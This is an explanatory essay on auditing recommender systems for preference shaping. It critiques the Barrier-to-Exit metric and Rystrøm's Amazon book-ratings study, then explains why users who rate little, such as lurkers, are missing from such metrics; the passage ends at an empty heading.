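# Detecting preference shaping by recommender systems: system-level audits and the people user-level metrics miss

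## What is preference shaping, and what is the difference between measuring users and measuring the system?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as books, videos or posts, for each user of a service. Online shops, streaming services and social media feeds depend on these systems because nobody can look through a catalogue of millions. The system uses a person's past behaviour, such as the books they bought and rated or the videos they watched to the end, to estimate what they want. A preference that a system or researcher infers from behaviour in this way is called a revealed preference, and it may differ from what the person actually wants.

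Preference shaping happens when the items a system shows people change what they want. There are commercial and technical reasons to suspect it. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse*, a study of Amazon's book recommendations, cites Shoshana Zuboff's argument that companies earn more from customers they can predict, and that steering people makes them more predictable. On the technical side, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because the catalogue holds more that suits them. Software trained to maximise engagement over a long period therefore scores better if people drift towards those tastes, and could encourage that drift without anyone at the company intending it.

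Neither argument shows that shaping occurs. It is hard to detect because the system bases its recommendations on a record of what a person wants, and those recommendations may change what the person wants.

### The feedback loop

For example, a reader who buys thrillers from an online bookshop starts with some interest in each kind of book, high for thrillers and low for cookery. The shop's recommender shows a handful of titles, mostly thrillers. The reader gives feedback by clicking on one, buying it and perhaps rating it five stars. The recommender then updates its model, which estimates what this reader will respond to, and uses it to choose the next page of recommendations.

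So far this describes software that gets better at guessing. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, added a further link: the reader's interest tomorrow may depend on what the shop displayed today. Write μ for interest, a for the recommendations shown, c for the feedback, θ for the model and t for the step in time. Then:

- Learning: θₜ₊₁ depends on θₜ, aₜ and cₜ.
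- Shaping: μₜ₊₁ may depend on μₜ, aₜ and cₜ.

Every recommender that updates itself does the learning. Whether the shaping also takes place, and how strongly, is an empirical matter.

Jiang and colleagues simulated what would happen if recommendations changed users' interests. They showed a simulated user five items at a time. Clicking an item raised the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it lowered that interest by the same amount. Under four of the five recommendation rules they tried, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five. Under the fifth rule, which picked items at random, interests still became extreme, but much more slowly. The simulation shows how small changes in interest can accumulate, but it isn't evidence that real people respond this way, because the researchers built those changes into the model.

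Explicit feedback is deliberate, such as a star rating, a review, or a tap on "Not Interested". Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour that the software treats as feedback, such as a click or the time a person spends on a video. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, note that systems treat stopping a video partway or playing a song several times as ratings. Both kinds of feedback are imperfect. The thriller reader may stop a film because the doorbell rang, and Rakova and Chowdhury cite several studies in which people rated the same item differently on different occasions.

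Now suppose that in March the reader buys four thrillers and gives each five stars, but by September buys and rates only cookery books. Any of three changes could produce these same ratings. The reader may have taken up cooking. The catalogue may have changed, with a favourite thriller writer no longer publishing and the shop stocking many new cookbooks. Or the recommender may have moved cookery to the top of the page, week after week, until the reader acquired a taste for it.

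Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, give the example of an app that recommends junk food, which might cause bad eating habits or reflect habits people already had. They argue that logs of past behaviour can rarely show which, because nobody observes the preferences directly and the system has been influencing the behaviour all along. Rystrøm describes a real case, a 2014 study of MovieLens, a film site run by the University of Minnesota. The study found that the variety of films recommended to people shrank slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations than for those who did not. A researcher who had looked only at the followers could easily have blamed the recommender for all of the narrowing.

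Telling the explanations apart requires knowing what would have happened to the same people under a different recommender, or under none. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the change that would have happened anyway a "natural" shift, and they approximate it by estimating how preferences would change if the system chose items at random. They acknowledge that this is a stand-in. A system that chooses at random still shows people items, so it can still affect their preferences.

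### Exposure, shaping and manipulation

Accusing a recommender of manipulating people involves three claims: the system changed what people saw (exposure), what they saw changed their preferences (shaping), and that change was wrongful, which makes it manipulation. Each claim can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Evidence about exposure comes from comparing a record of what the system displayed with what some other system would have displayed. If cookery fills half of the thriller reader's page and would have filled a tenth of it under a plain bestseller list, the recommender changed the reader's exposure. This effect is easy to overstate, because the reader also hears about books from friends and newspapers. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, distinguishes what people say they prefer, what the service shows them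 and what they click, and warns that logged exposure is not total exposure.

People also choose among the items they are offered. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) simulated this in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. When artificial users started from one far-right item and picked blindly among the recommendations, the far-right share of their feed rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. When they chose by their own tastes, they never consumed more extreme material than they would have picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender. The simulation shows that a feed can shift in one direction without consumption shifting with it. It cannot show whether exposure would have changed users' tastes, because those were fixed in advance.

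Showing that a system shaped preferences requires, besides a record of what it displayed, a comparison with people whom it treated differently and a measure of preference other than the system's own estimate. A person's preference and the system's estimate of it are easy to confuse. If the bookshop starts recommending more cookery to the reader, its model has changed, but it may only have detected a hobby the reader already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a live platform, sought to measure how far the platform's learned picture of each user was from the user's underlying preference. The researchers could not observe this gap, so they used a proxy, which was how much celebrity content the platform had recommended to each person before the experiment. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how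 much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Proof of shaping is also not proof of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. People's preferences can change without manipulation, and many changes are welcome, as when someone asks a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. Whether influence is wrongful because it is hidden, harmful, intended or something else is an ethical question that ratings data cannot answer.

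### Scores for people and tests of the system

The evidence can come from user-level metrics or system-level audits. A user-level metric is computed from one person's record and is undefined when that record contains too little data. For example, Rakova and Chowdhury's Barrier-to-Exit is a proxy for the effort a person must make before a system recognises that their preference has changed. A system-level audit tests the recommender's behaviour or effects and does not need a rating history from each person it concerns. Rystrøm, who applied Barrier-to-Exit to Amazon, recommends moving towards system-level measurement to cover more people.

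Averaging a user-level metric over many people does not make it a system-level metric. The simplest reason is that the average covers only the people who have a score. Suppose the bookshop has 1,000 customers, of whom 10 have rated enough books to receive one. If the shop gave the other 990 a new recommender that pushed a single publisher's titles, the average could stay exactly the same.

Averaging also fails to supply the missing counterfactual. It smooths out individual quirks, so one reader's new hobby hardly matters in a sample of 50,000. But a change that reaches everybody at once, such as a boom in cookbook publishing, remains in the average and looks just like an effect of the recommender. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes associational metrics, which summarise what happened under the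 current system, from interventional metrics, which concern what would happen if the auditor changed something. An average of scores from past ratings is associational, however many people it includes. Interventional metrics are written with "do", here with A for the recommendations and O for the person's feedback. P(O | do(A)) is the probability of each response when the auditor sets the recommendations, which bears on how the system affects people. P(A | do(O)) is the probability of each recommendation when the auditor sets the feedback, which bears on how readily the system responds to people.

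Some effects appear only across a group of people. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) separates individual outcomes, such as whether each customer buys a wider range of products, from systemic ones, such as whether the range bought by all customers together widens. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, ten readers might each buy from a different genre until a shop recommends the same celebrity memoir to all of them and each spends half their budget on it. Each reader now buys a wider range of books, but one book takes half of all sales, where before no genre took more than a tenth.

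Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, found a version of this in simulations built on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. When they compared end results, heavier reliance on recommendations could go with more varied individual consumption, while overall demand often concentrated on popular items. When they held reliance constant and followed simulated users over time, individual variety fell under every recommender they tested. A researcher who averaged individual diversity at a single moment would have missed both the concentration and the decline.

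Measuring collective outcomes does not by itself bring everyone in. Barlacchi and colleagues kept only people who had been active for at least three months of each year, which cut the Amazon sample from 5,027 people to 1,021 and the Last.fm sample from 992 to 366. What frees an audit from the need for long personal histories is the way it produces its evidence, and there are three main ways:

- With test accounts, also called sock puppets, researchers operate accounts of their own and record what the system shows them, as Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, did on TikTok.
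- In experiments with real users, researchers or the company assign people at random to different recommendations and compare what happens to the groups.
- In an inspection from inside, an auditor examines the model, the objective that engineers train it to maximise, and the company's logs.

### Lurkers and sporadic users

The choice between these approaches matters most for people who leave little data. Active raters have left enough ratings for a researcher to compute a user-level metric, but two other groups have not, each for a different reason.

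A lurker uses a service, perhaps heavily, but does not rate, post or comment. The word comes from early online forums, where it meant someone who read the messages regularly but seldom or never wrote one. To count lurkers, Nonnecke and Preece (2000), in *Lurker demographics*, defined them as members who had posted nothing in 12 weeks. Across 109 email discussion lists, lurkers averaged 46% of members on health-support lists and 82% on software-support lists. Nonnecke and Preece recognized that the line was hard to draw, since it is unclear whether to count someone who posts once and never again, writes privately to other members, or is away on holiday.

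A sporadic user uses a service too rarely to leave a usable record, whether or not they rate items. Someone who buys two books a year and reviews both is a sporadic user but not a lurker. A lurker can be a frequent user, such as someone who reads a thriller every week but has never reviewed one.

Counts of people who do not post tend to mix the two groups. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 49% of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024, though a change of method makes that trend only indicative. Pew Research Center (2024) found that about half of US adults on TikTok had never posted a video. Some people who don't post watch for hours a day, and others hardly open the app. Posting a video is also a bigger step than tapping a star, so neither figure measures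 how many people never rate anything.

The difference matters because a company can observe a lurker very well. TikTok (2023) gives watching a longer video from beginning to end as an example of a strong indicator of interest, and that takes no rating or comment. Kaplan and colleagues likewise describe a feed that starts inferring interests from signals such as how long a person watches. A lurker who opens the app every evening therefore gives the company many implicit signals for close personalisation, but is missing from the data of an outside researcher who has only public ratings. The company's logs would fill that gap, but they would help much less with sporadic users, who leave little data there too. TikTok shows newcomers who choose no categories of interest a general feed of popular videos until it has their first likes, comments and replays, and a person who opens the app twice a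 year may supply very few of those.

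## How does a user-level metric work, and what did it find on Amazon?

Barrier-to-Exit follows one person's ratings in one category from a high point to a low one, so researchers cannot compute it for lurkers or most sporadic users. Rakova and Chowdhury defined the metric in 2019 and demonstrated it on film ratings from MovieLens. In 2023 Rystrøm adapted it to book ratings on Amazon and found that scores had risen over 20 years. Whether Amazon's recommender contributed to the rise depends on how the score is calculated.

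Suppose the thriller reader from the bookshop is tiring of thrillers, but the shop keeps recommending them and the reader keeps buying and rating a few. Eventually the reader rates so few that a system learning from those ratings would stop treating this person as a thriller fan. Barrier-to-Exit adds up the ratings the reader gave during this decline. A large total is supposed to mean that moving away from thrillers took a lot of effort.

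### From star ratings to a score

The calculation begins with the reader's revealed preference for one category in one period, which in Rystrøm's data is a quarter of a year. For every book the reader rated in that quarter, the researcher multiplies the star rating by the book's relevance to the category, then adds up the results:

cₜ = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ

Here r is a rating from 1 to 5, m is the relevance from 0 to 1, and n is the number of books rated. If the reader gives five stars to a spy thriller (relevance 1), four to a crime novel (relevance 0.6) and five to a cookbook (relevance 0), the revealed preference for thrillers is 5 + 2.4 + 0 = 7.4.

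The relevance figures for MovieLens come from labels that people gave some of the films by hand, which software could extend to the rest. The Amazon data had no such labels, so Rystrøm estimated relevance from how often two categories appear on the same books. For example, a horror novel counts as highly relevant to thrillers if the two categories usually appear together.

The researcher then works out the range in which the reader's values normally fall. Its edges, called interaction thresholds, come from a rolling window of recent periods:

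- Upper threshold: Xₜ = mean + 2 × standard deviation
- Lower threshold: Yₜ = mean − 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread around their mean. Rakova and Chowdhury meant the thresholds to represent what the system has come to expect of the person, but the researcher computes them from the person's ratings without looking at the recommender's model.

A score exists once a value has gone above the upper threshold and a later value has gone below the lower one. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the values in between:

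Barrier-to-Exit = Σ cₜ, over the periods between the two crossings in which Yₜ < cₜ < Xₜ

The following invented example holds the thresholds at 20 and 4 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Quarter | Revealed preference for thrillers | Position | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | above the upper threshold | nothing |
| 2 | 12 | between the thresholds | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | between the thresholds | 10 |
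| 4 | 8 | between the thresholds | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | below the lower threshold | nothing |

The reader's Barrier-to-Exit is 30 by Rystrøm's formula. Rakova and Chowdhury's text also counts the end points, which would make it 56. The choice affects comparisons between people. A reader who left faster, with values of 24, 12 and 2, would score 12 by Rystrøm's formula and 38 with the end points. The slower exit therefore scores two and a half times as much as the faster one by Rystrøm's formula, but only about one and a half times as much with the end points.

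### What raises and lowers the score

The formula uses only the feedback, one of the four quantities in the feedback loop, and leaves out the recommendations. Two readers could therefore both produce the values 24, 12, 10, 8 and 2 for different reasons. The shop might have kept recommending thrillers to the first reader all year, but switched the second to cookery straight away, when that reader still wanted to finish a series. Both would score 30, although only the first met any resistance from the recommender.

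The score also depends on how much a person rates. A reader who rates twice as many books at every stage, and gives the same star ratings, has values of 48, 24, 20, 16 and 4 and thresholds of 40 and 8. The score doubles to 60, even though the reader's interest faded in the same proportions over the same number of quarters. Dividing each score by the upper threshold would give 1.5 for both readers. Rystrøm kept the raw sum and adjusted for the number of ratings in the later statistical analysis.

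Because the metric adds up stars, five one-star thrillers count as much as one five-star thriller, so a reader who hated five books looks as keen as one who loved a single book. Rystrøm gives the example of someone who always rates thrillers four stars and should therefore have narrow thresholds. Under the formula, that holds only if the person also rates a similar number of thrillers each quarter. A reader who gives four stars to one thriller in spring and to six in summer gets values of 4 and 24, a wide range even though their opinion of thrillers hasn't changed.

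Some exits produce no score. If the reader drops from 24 straight to 2, there is nothing between the crossings to add up, so the formula leaves the score undefined instead of setting it to zero. These abrupt exits may be the easiest ones, and omitting them can move the average in the wrong direction. Suppose five readers score 10 and five score 30, for an average of 20. The shop then makes its recommender more responsive. The five who scored 10 now leave thrillers in a single step and have no score, while the other five improve from 30 to 25. The average rises from 20 to 25, although leaving became easier for all ten.

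People whom a recommender permanently keeps in a category also have no score, since they never cross the lower threshold. The metric also doesn't cover movement from low to high. A system might do a great deal to keep the thriller reader from forming a new interest by never showing them a cookbook, and Barrier-to-Exit would not detect it.

### How long a record the score needs

The worked example held the thresholds fixed partly because an unusual value in the window pulls the mean towards it and widens the standard deviation. If the thresholds had been calculated from those five quarters alone, they would have been about 27 and −5, and neither 24 nor 2 would have crossed them.

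Suppose a reader rates no cookbooks for four quarters and then enough to make the fifth value 100. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is about 44.7, so the upper threshold is about 109, and the reader has not crossed it. If the last value were 1,000, it would still fall short, because the threshold would rise to about 1,094.

This holds for any five values. A single value lies furthest from the mean, measured in standard deviations, when all the others are equal. With one value of x and the rest at 0 in a window of k periods, the mean is x/k and the standard deviation is x/√k. The distance between the value and the mean is then

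(x − x/k) ÷ (x/√k) = (k − 1)/√k standard deviations.

This limit is 1.79 for five periods, below the 2 that a crossing must exceed, and 2.04 for six. So if thresholds are set separately for each category, nobody can cross one with fewer than six periods in the window. (Some software divides by k instead of k − 1 when computing a standard deviation. The limit is then √(k − 1), which is exactly 2 at five periods, so a crossing still takes six.) In quarterly data, six periods means ratings covering at least a year and a half. Rystrøm's paper writes the window length as v and gives no number for it.

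Six periods is the bare minimum. With five quarters at 0 and a sixth at 100, the upper threshold is about 98, so the reader just crosses it. If two of the earlier quarters had been 20 instead of 0, the threshold would have been about 101 and the reader would not have crossed it.

The lower threshold is even harder to cross for people with uneven habits. Revealed preference is a sum of stars, so it cannot be negative. When the standard deviation is more than half the mean, the lower threshold is below zero and no value can fall below it. Someone who binges on thrillers every other quarter and then abandons them may never be counted as having left.

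However, both papers average the thresholds across all of a person's categories, and the score as Rystrøm prints it uses these averages. Averaging removes the six-period minimum. Suppose a reader's thriller values over three quarters are 10, 10 and 30, while cookery stays at 4. The upper threshold is about 40 for thrillers alone and 4 for cookery, so the average is about 22. The thriller value of 30 crosses that average after three quarters.

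Averaging the thresholds also changes what a crossing means. A value above a category's own threshold is high compared with that person's past in the category, whereas a value above an averaged threshold may only show that the category is one of the person's favourites. A change in one category can also produce a score in another. For example, a reader's thriller value might stay at 6 every quarter while their cookery value jumps from a steady 1 to a steady 20. With a three-quarter window, the two averaged thresholds both start at 3.5, spread apart while cookery is changing, and settle at 13. The thriller value starts above both thresholds, spends two quarters between them and ends below both. This gives the reader a thriller score of 12, even though they rated thrillers the same way throughout.

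### From MovieLens to Amazon

Some of the metric's assumptions come from MovieLens, the service on which Rakova and Chowdhury demonstrated it. MovieLens exists to collect ratings and recommend films based on them, so a person who wants different films has a good reason to rate differently. Ratings on Amazon mainly help other customers choose. Rystrøm points out that rating there also takes more effort and money, since a reviewer has to write something in public and has usually paid for the book.

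The requirement of 20 ratings had different effects on MovieLens and Amazon. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) describes an early MovieLens dataset of 6,040 people, all of whom had met the site's requirement to rate at least 20 films before using its recommender. Rystrøm followed the same convention on Amazon by keeping only people with more than 20 ratings. But Amazon recommends books to customers who have never rated one, so the rule selected an unusual minority there.

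MovieLens has its own weakness for studying change over time. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, examined 24,812 people who joined and finished rating between 2015 and 2018. About 49% gave all their ratings within a single day, and almost 86% within five days. Most were rating films they had seen at some point in the past. The site showed them a page of films to rate and used their ratings to choose each new page.

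A run of ratings that moves from comedies to war films may therefore reflect the order of the pages rather than a change of taste. In *SplitLight*, Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026) found that the median time between a person's first and last rating was 0.05 days, a little over an hour, in the dataset of 6,040 people, and about an hour in a larger MovieLens release. In the smaller dataset, 53% of ratings shared a timestamp with another by the same person, so the order of those ratings is uncertain. They conclude that MovieLens may not represent long-term preferences, which Barrier-to-Exit is about.

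Amazon ratings are better suited to detecting changes of interest. Volodkevich and colleagues also examined Amazon ratings of beauty products, where the median person's ratings spanned a year. Book ratings may be timed differently, but when people rate purchases as they make them, their ratings can at least capture a change of interest.

The Amazon data has fewer ratings per person than MovieLens, though. People in Rystrøm's filtered data had rated 43 books on average. Rystrøm gives the MovieLens average as about 740, which looks too high for the usual research datasets, since the two that Volodkevich and colleagues analysed average 166 and 144. Even those users left three or four times as many ratings as the Amazon reviewers, whose ratings were spread over years and several categories.

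A metric has to suit the service it measures, but comparing services requires a metric that works on all of them. Rystrøm describes this as a dilemma of portability. Barrier-to-Exit does not work well across services because the score grows with the number of ratings. A site where people rate hundreds of films will tend to produce higher scores than a shop where they rate a few dozen books, regardless of how each recommender behaves. The Amazon study avoided this problem by looking for a trend within one service.

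### The trend in Amazon's book ratings

Rystrøm started from about 51 million ratings that some 15 million people gave to books on Amazon between 1998 and 2018. Only about 51,000 of those people had enough ratings and a change of the right kind to receive a score. Together they received 84,806 scores in 330 categories.

To look for a trend, Rystrøm fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same people and categories:

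log(Barrier-to-Exit) = β₀ + β₁ × years since 1998 + β₂ × log(activity) + person effect + category effect + remainder

The person and category effects give each person and each category its own baseline. For instance, if romance readers always score higher than gardeners, a growing share of romance readers should not show up as a trend. Activity is the number of ratings the person made during the period the score covers. The model has to include it because the score is a sum and grows with the number of ratings.

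The coefficient for time was 0.018, so scores grew by about 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. Its standard error was 0.001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. As Rystrøm acknowledges, even a tiny effect would pass a significance test with this many observations. The size of the effect is therefore more informative. The activity coefficient was 0.61, which means that doubling the number of ratings in the period was associated with a score about 53% higher, a larger increase than the one over 20 years.

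The rise is small in absolute terms. The fitted line rises from about 1.15 to 1.5 on the log scale, or from roughly 3.2 to 4.5 in the score's original units. That 1.3-point increase is only slightly more than the difference between a three-star and a four-star rating of one fully relevant book. The coefficients imply that the typical score was based on about four ratings.

Rystrøm reports several checks. He originally planned a model without activity, but its errors fell into two upward-sloping bands, suggesting that the model left out something important. Adding activity partly fixed this. Some categories still fitted badly, so another version left out the eight worst. The last check replaced the logarithm with a gamma model, which suits positive numbers with a long tail of high values.

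| Model | Scores | Categories | Growth per year | Activity coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 84,806 | 330 | 1.8% | 0.61 |
| Worst-fitting categories removed | 77,058 | 322 | 1.8% | 0.62 |
| Gamma model | 84,806 | 330 | about 3% | 0.63 |

The second row eases the concern about the odd categories. The gamma model fitted so poorly that Rystrøm draws no conclusion from it. If anything, it is a reason for caution about the 43% figure, since growth of 3% a year would compound to more than 80% over the same period. Another weakness is that few people had scores in the early years, so a handful of them can have a large influence on the slope.

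These checks concern whether the scores rose, and the upward direction survived all of them. None of them concerns why the scores rose.

### Did the recommender cause the rise?

Most people in the study had only one score, so the trend comes largely from comparing people who left a category in the early years with different people who left one later. It is weak evidence of whether any given reader found leaving harder over time. Including person effects does little to fix this, because someone with a single score can't be compared with themselves in another year.

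Those later customers may have differed from the earlier ones in many ways. The IEEE Computer Society reports that Amazon has grown a hundredfold since it introduced its early recommendation method. People who bought books online in 1999 were early adopters, but by 2018 the practice was common. The catalogue changed too. If publishers brought out more long series, readers might take longer to move on from a genre, and scores would rise with any recommender or none.

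A comparison group would help separate these explanations. One could compute the same scores for similar readers at a shop without personalised recommendations, or for Amazon customers who had turned theirs off. If scores also rose by 1.8% a year in the comparison group, Amazon's recommender would be an unlikely cause. Rystrøm had no such group, and no record of what Amazon recommended to anyone. Recommendations are also only one way readers find books. Tech Policy Press' *Auditing Amazon Recommender Systems* cites a 2015 estimate that the "customers who bought this also bought" lists drove 30% of traffic for books and ebooks, which is a large enough share for a recommender to have effects.

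Adjusting for activity creates another problem. If a recommender made an interest harder to leave, we would expect people to rate more books before the change registered. The model counts those extra ratings as activity and removes their effect from the trend. Rystrøm also found no strong relation between time and the number of ratings people gave while leaving an interest, which is arguably the most direct measure of their effort. The score for a given number of ratings did increase over the years.

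Several things could produce that growth. If Amazon's reviewers became more generous over the years, that alone would have raised scores, since three five-star ratings of fully relevant thrillers add 15 to a score and three four-star ratings add 12. Scores would also have risen if people rated books that fitted their categories more closely, or if more of their ratings fell between the two crossings and fewer at the ends. The model has no term for any of these changes. A recommender that kept offering readers close matches might have caused the closer fit, but so might readers getting better at finding what they liked.

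It is also unclear whether Amazon's recommender relied much on ratings. It used them at one time. The item-to-item method worked from products a customer had bought or rated, and the IEEE Computer Society shows a 2003 page called "Your Recommendations" where customers could add their own ratings. Later accounts emphasize other signals. Communications of the ACM's *How Today's Recommender Systems Use Machine Learning* describes a move from purchase history alone to a mix that includes what customers have viewed. *The effectiveness of a two-layer neural network for recommendations*, a paper from Amazon, describes a recommender that learns from implicit feedback such as purchases, listens or watches.

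In a compliance report under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Amazon (2026) listed the data it uses to personalise advertising. The list includes searches, products viewed, orders, and videos watched or books read, but does not mention star ratings. The system that recommends books may use different data. Still, Rystrøm accepts that the main feedback loop on Amazon probably depends on buying and browsing.

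This makes the score a weaker measure of what it is supposed to capture. A reader who starts looking at cookbooks may get cookery recommendations within the hour, without rating anything, while their occasional thriller reviews keep raising their Barrier-to-Exit score. If Amazon came to rely more on browsing between 1998 and 2018, its system could have become quicker to recognise new interests while the scores rose. The published ratings are not enough to rule this out.

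Rystrøm opens the discussion by calling the trend evidence that Amazon's recommender "has indeed made it more difficult to change preferences", but later concedes that there is no "smoking gun" for preference manipulation. Both could be true, because a system can make change harder without doing anything wrongful. But the concession is based on the indirect proxy, the unusual sample and the statistical problems, which weaken the earlier statement just as much. The results support a narrower claim. Among frequent reviewers whose ratings in a category went from unusually high to unusually low, the sum in between grew by about 1.8% a year once the number of ratings was held constant. That fits the theory that companies make their customers more predictable, but it fits several more ordinary explanations equally well.

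Nobody appears to have since applied Barrier-to-Exit to another service or published a test of whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Anyone who runs a recommender could test this fairly easily by making one version slow to respond to new interests, randomly assigning people to it, and checking whether their scores were higher than other users'. Outside researchers could more directly have a test account drop an interest and measure how long the system keeps recommending it.

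## Who is missing from metrics built on active raters, and what happens to them?

Even if such tests showed that Barrier-to-Exit measures what it should, very few people would have a score. Rystrøm's data covers about 15 million people who rated books on Amazon, and roughly one in 300 of them received a score. Customers who never rated a book do not appear in the data. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how Amazon's recommender affects most customers.

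### How many people have no score

| Group | People | Share of the 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rated at least one book | about 15,000,000 | 100% |
| Gave more than 20 ratings | about 350,000 | 2.3% |
| Received a score | 50,626 | 0.34% |

Rystrøm reports smaller shares, 0.6% for people with more than 20 ratings and 0.1% for people with a score, but these do not match the counts. The paper probably divided the counts by the 51 million ratings instead of the 15 million people, which would give about 0.7% and 0.1%. The number of ratings per person also fits the counts better than the reported shares. The 350,000 active raters left about 30% of all ratings, or about 44 each, which is close to the average of 43 that Rystrøm reports. If they made up only 0.6% of the 15 million people, there would be 90,000 of them with about 170 ratings each.

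People can lack a score because they never rate, rate too little, or give ratings that never cross the thresholds. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many customers never rate. If one book buyer in ten had ever left a rating (an invented figure), only one buyer in 3,000 would have a score.

The metrics leave out about 14.65 million people who rated too little, averaging between two and three ratings each. Some are sporadic users, but others may read every week and seldom rate.

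The thresholds then remove about 300,000 of the 350,000 active raters, or 86%. A few of these people may have left a category in a single jump, which also produces no score. The rest never went from an unusually high value in a category to an unusually low one.

### When the outcome decides who gets measured

A reader who never crosses the lower threshold gets no score, whether they are a contented thriller fan or someone the recommender has kept reading thrillers for ten years. The metric therefore omits the people for whom leaving a genre is hardest.

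Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because what a researcher wants to measure affects who gets measured. Timing people as they leave a maze has the same flaw, since anyone still lost inside is left out of the average.

Suppose 100 readers want to give up thrillers, and the shop replaces its recommender with one that makes leaving harder for all of them.

| Readers | Score under the old recommender | Score under the new recommender |
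|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 11 |
| 30 | 20 | 22 |
| 20 | 40 | none, because they never leave |
| Average of the scores | 19 | about 15 |

The average falls even though every reader is worse off. Abrupt exits can instead make an improving recommender look worse. The 1.8% yearly growth on Amazon could therefore overstate or understate any real change among active raters.

Medical researchers have a partial remedy for this problem. If patients are still alive when a trial ends, researchers record that they survived at least that long instead of dropping them. A study of recommenders could likewise record a reader who still rates thrillers after six years as taking at least six years to leave. This would bring many of the 300,000 unscored active raters back into the analysis, but it would not distinguish contented fans from people who are stuck, and it would still leave out people with few or no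 ratings.

### What the scores imply about everyone else

Suppose that 60% of the people with scores found it harder to change their preferences because of the recommender. The figure is invented, since Rystrøm's data cannot supply one. To find the share among all 15 million people, write s for the share who have a score, q for the share of scored people whom the recommender affected, and u for the share of unscored people whom it affected:

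share of everyone affected = s × q + (1 − s) × u

Here s is 0.0034 and q is 0.6, but u is unknown, so the total could be anywhere from 0.2%, if the recommender affected none of the unscored people, to 99.9%, if it affected all of them.

These two figures are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest answers the data allows without any assumption about the missing people. They are 1 − s apart, whatever the value of q. A random sample of 50,000 would be enough to estimate q to within half a percentage point, but the bounds for everyone would still be more than 99 points apart. Even among active raters, 14% of whom have scores, the bounds run from about 9% to 94%. The average score has no upper bound, because Barrier-to-Exit has no maximum.

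A researcher can narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on how much unscored people differ from scored people. If the shares in the two groups differ by at most 20 points, the overall share falls between about 40% and 80%. However, the ratings give no reason to choose a limit of 20 points over one of 50.

If researchers could study a random 1,000 of the unscored people by a method that needs no ratings, they could estimate u to within about three points. For a question about all customers, that sample would be more useful than another 50,000 scores from active raters.

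### Why reweighting cannot bring back people who never rate

Researchers often try to correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. One common method weights each person by 1 divided by the probability that their data appears in the sample.

Suppose a bookshop has 100 keen customers, each with a 50% chance of leaving ratings, and 900 occasional customers, each with a 1% chance. On average, 50 keen customers and 9 occasional ones will leave ratings, so keen customers make up 85% of the sample but only 10% of all customers. Giving each keen rater a weight of 2 and each occasional rater a weight of 100 restores the true proportions, because the 50 keen raters then count as 100 people and the 9 occasional raters count as 900.

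In symbols, if y is what the researcher measures for each person, p is that person's probability of appearing and N is the number of customers, then

estimated average = (1/N) × the sum of y/p over everyone who appears

A person appears with probability p and contributes y/p when they do, so their average contribution is p × y/p = y. The method therefore gives the right answer on average, as long as p is correct and above zero for everyone.

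Recommender researchers use the same idea to correct for items that people have not rated. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues explain in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* that each observed rating is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed. They note that the results depend on how well the researcher models those chances, and that the estimates can vary a lot from sample to sample. The bookshop example has both problems. If the researcher puts the occasional customers' probability at 2% instead of 1%, the nine raters stand for 450 people instead of 900. If one of the nine answers a yes-or-no question differently, the estimate for the whole shop moves by ten percentage points.

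The probabilities are hard to model because which ratings are missing is related to what people like. People mostly choose films and books they expect to enjoy, and recommendations further influence those choices. Adomavicius and colleagues note that clicks and other behaviour have the same weakness, since a person may not click on an item simply because they never knew about it.

If 1,000 lurkers who will never leave a rating are added, their probability of rating is zero, so their weight, 1 divided by that probability, is undefined. In practice, the researcher has no ratings from them to reweight. The weighted sample still describes only the original 1,000 customers, who are now half of the total. The researcher could assume that lurkers resemble occasional raters, but that is a guess, like the 20-point assumption. The same problem arises when a recommender keeps someone in one category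 permanently. A person who never leaves cannot have a Barrier-to-Exit score, and reweighting other people's scores cannot make them represent that person.

Asking people to rate randomly chosen items solves only part of the problem. In *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023) used a Yahoo music dataset that includes both ordinary ratings and a separate set in which the missing ratings are random. They measured how unevenly ratings were spread across songs with the Gini index, which is 0 when every song has the same number of ratings and approaches 1 when a few songs have nearly all of them. The index was 0.56 for the ordinary ratings and 0.08 for the separate set. The separate set largely removes the effect of people choosing what to rate, but the 5,400 people in it were all willing to rate songs.

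### How common lurkers are

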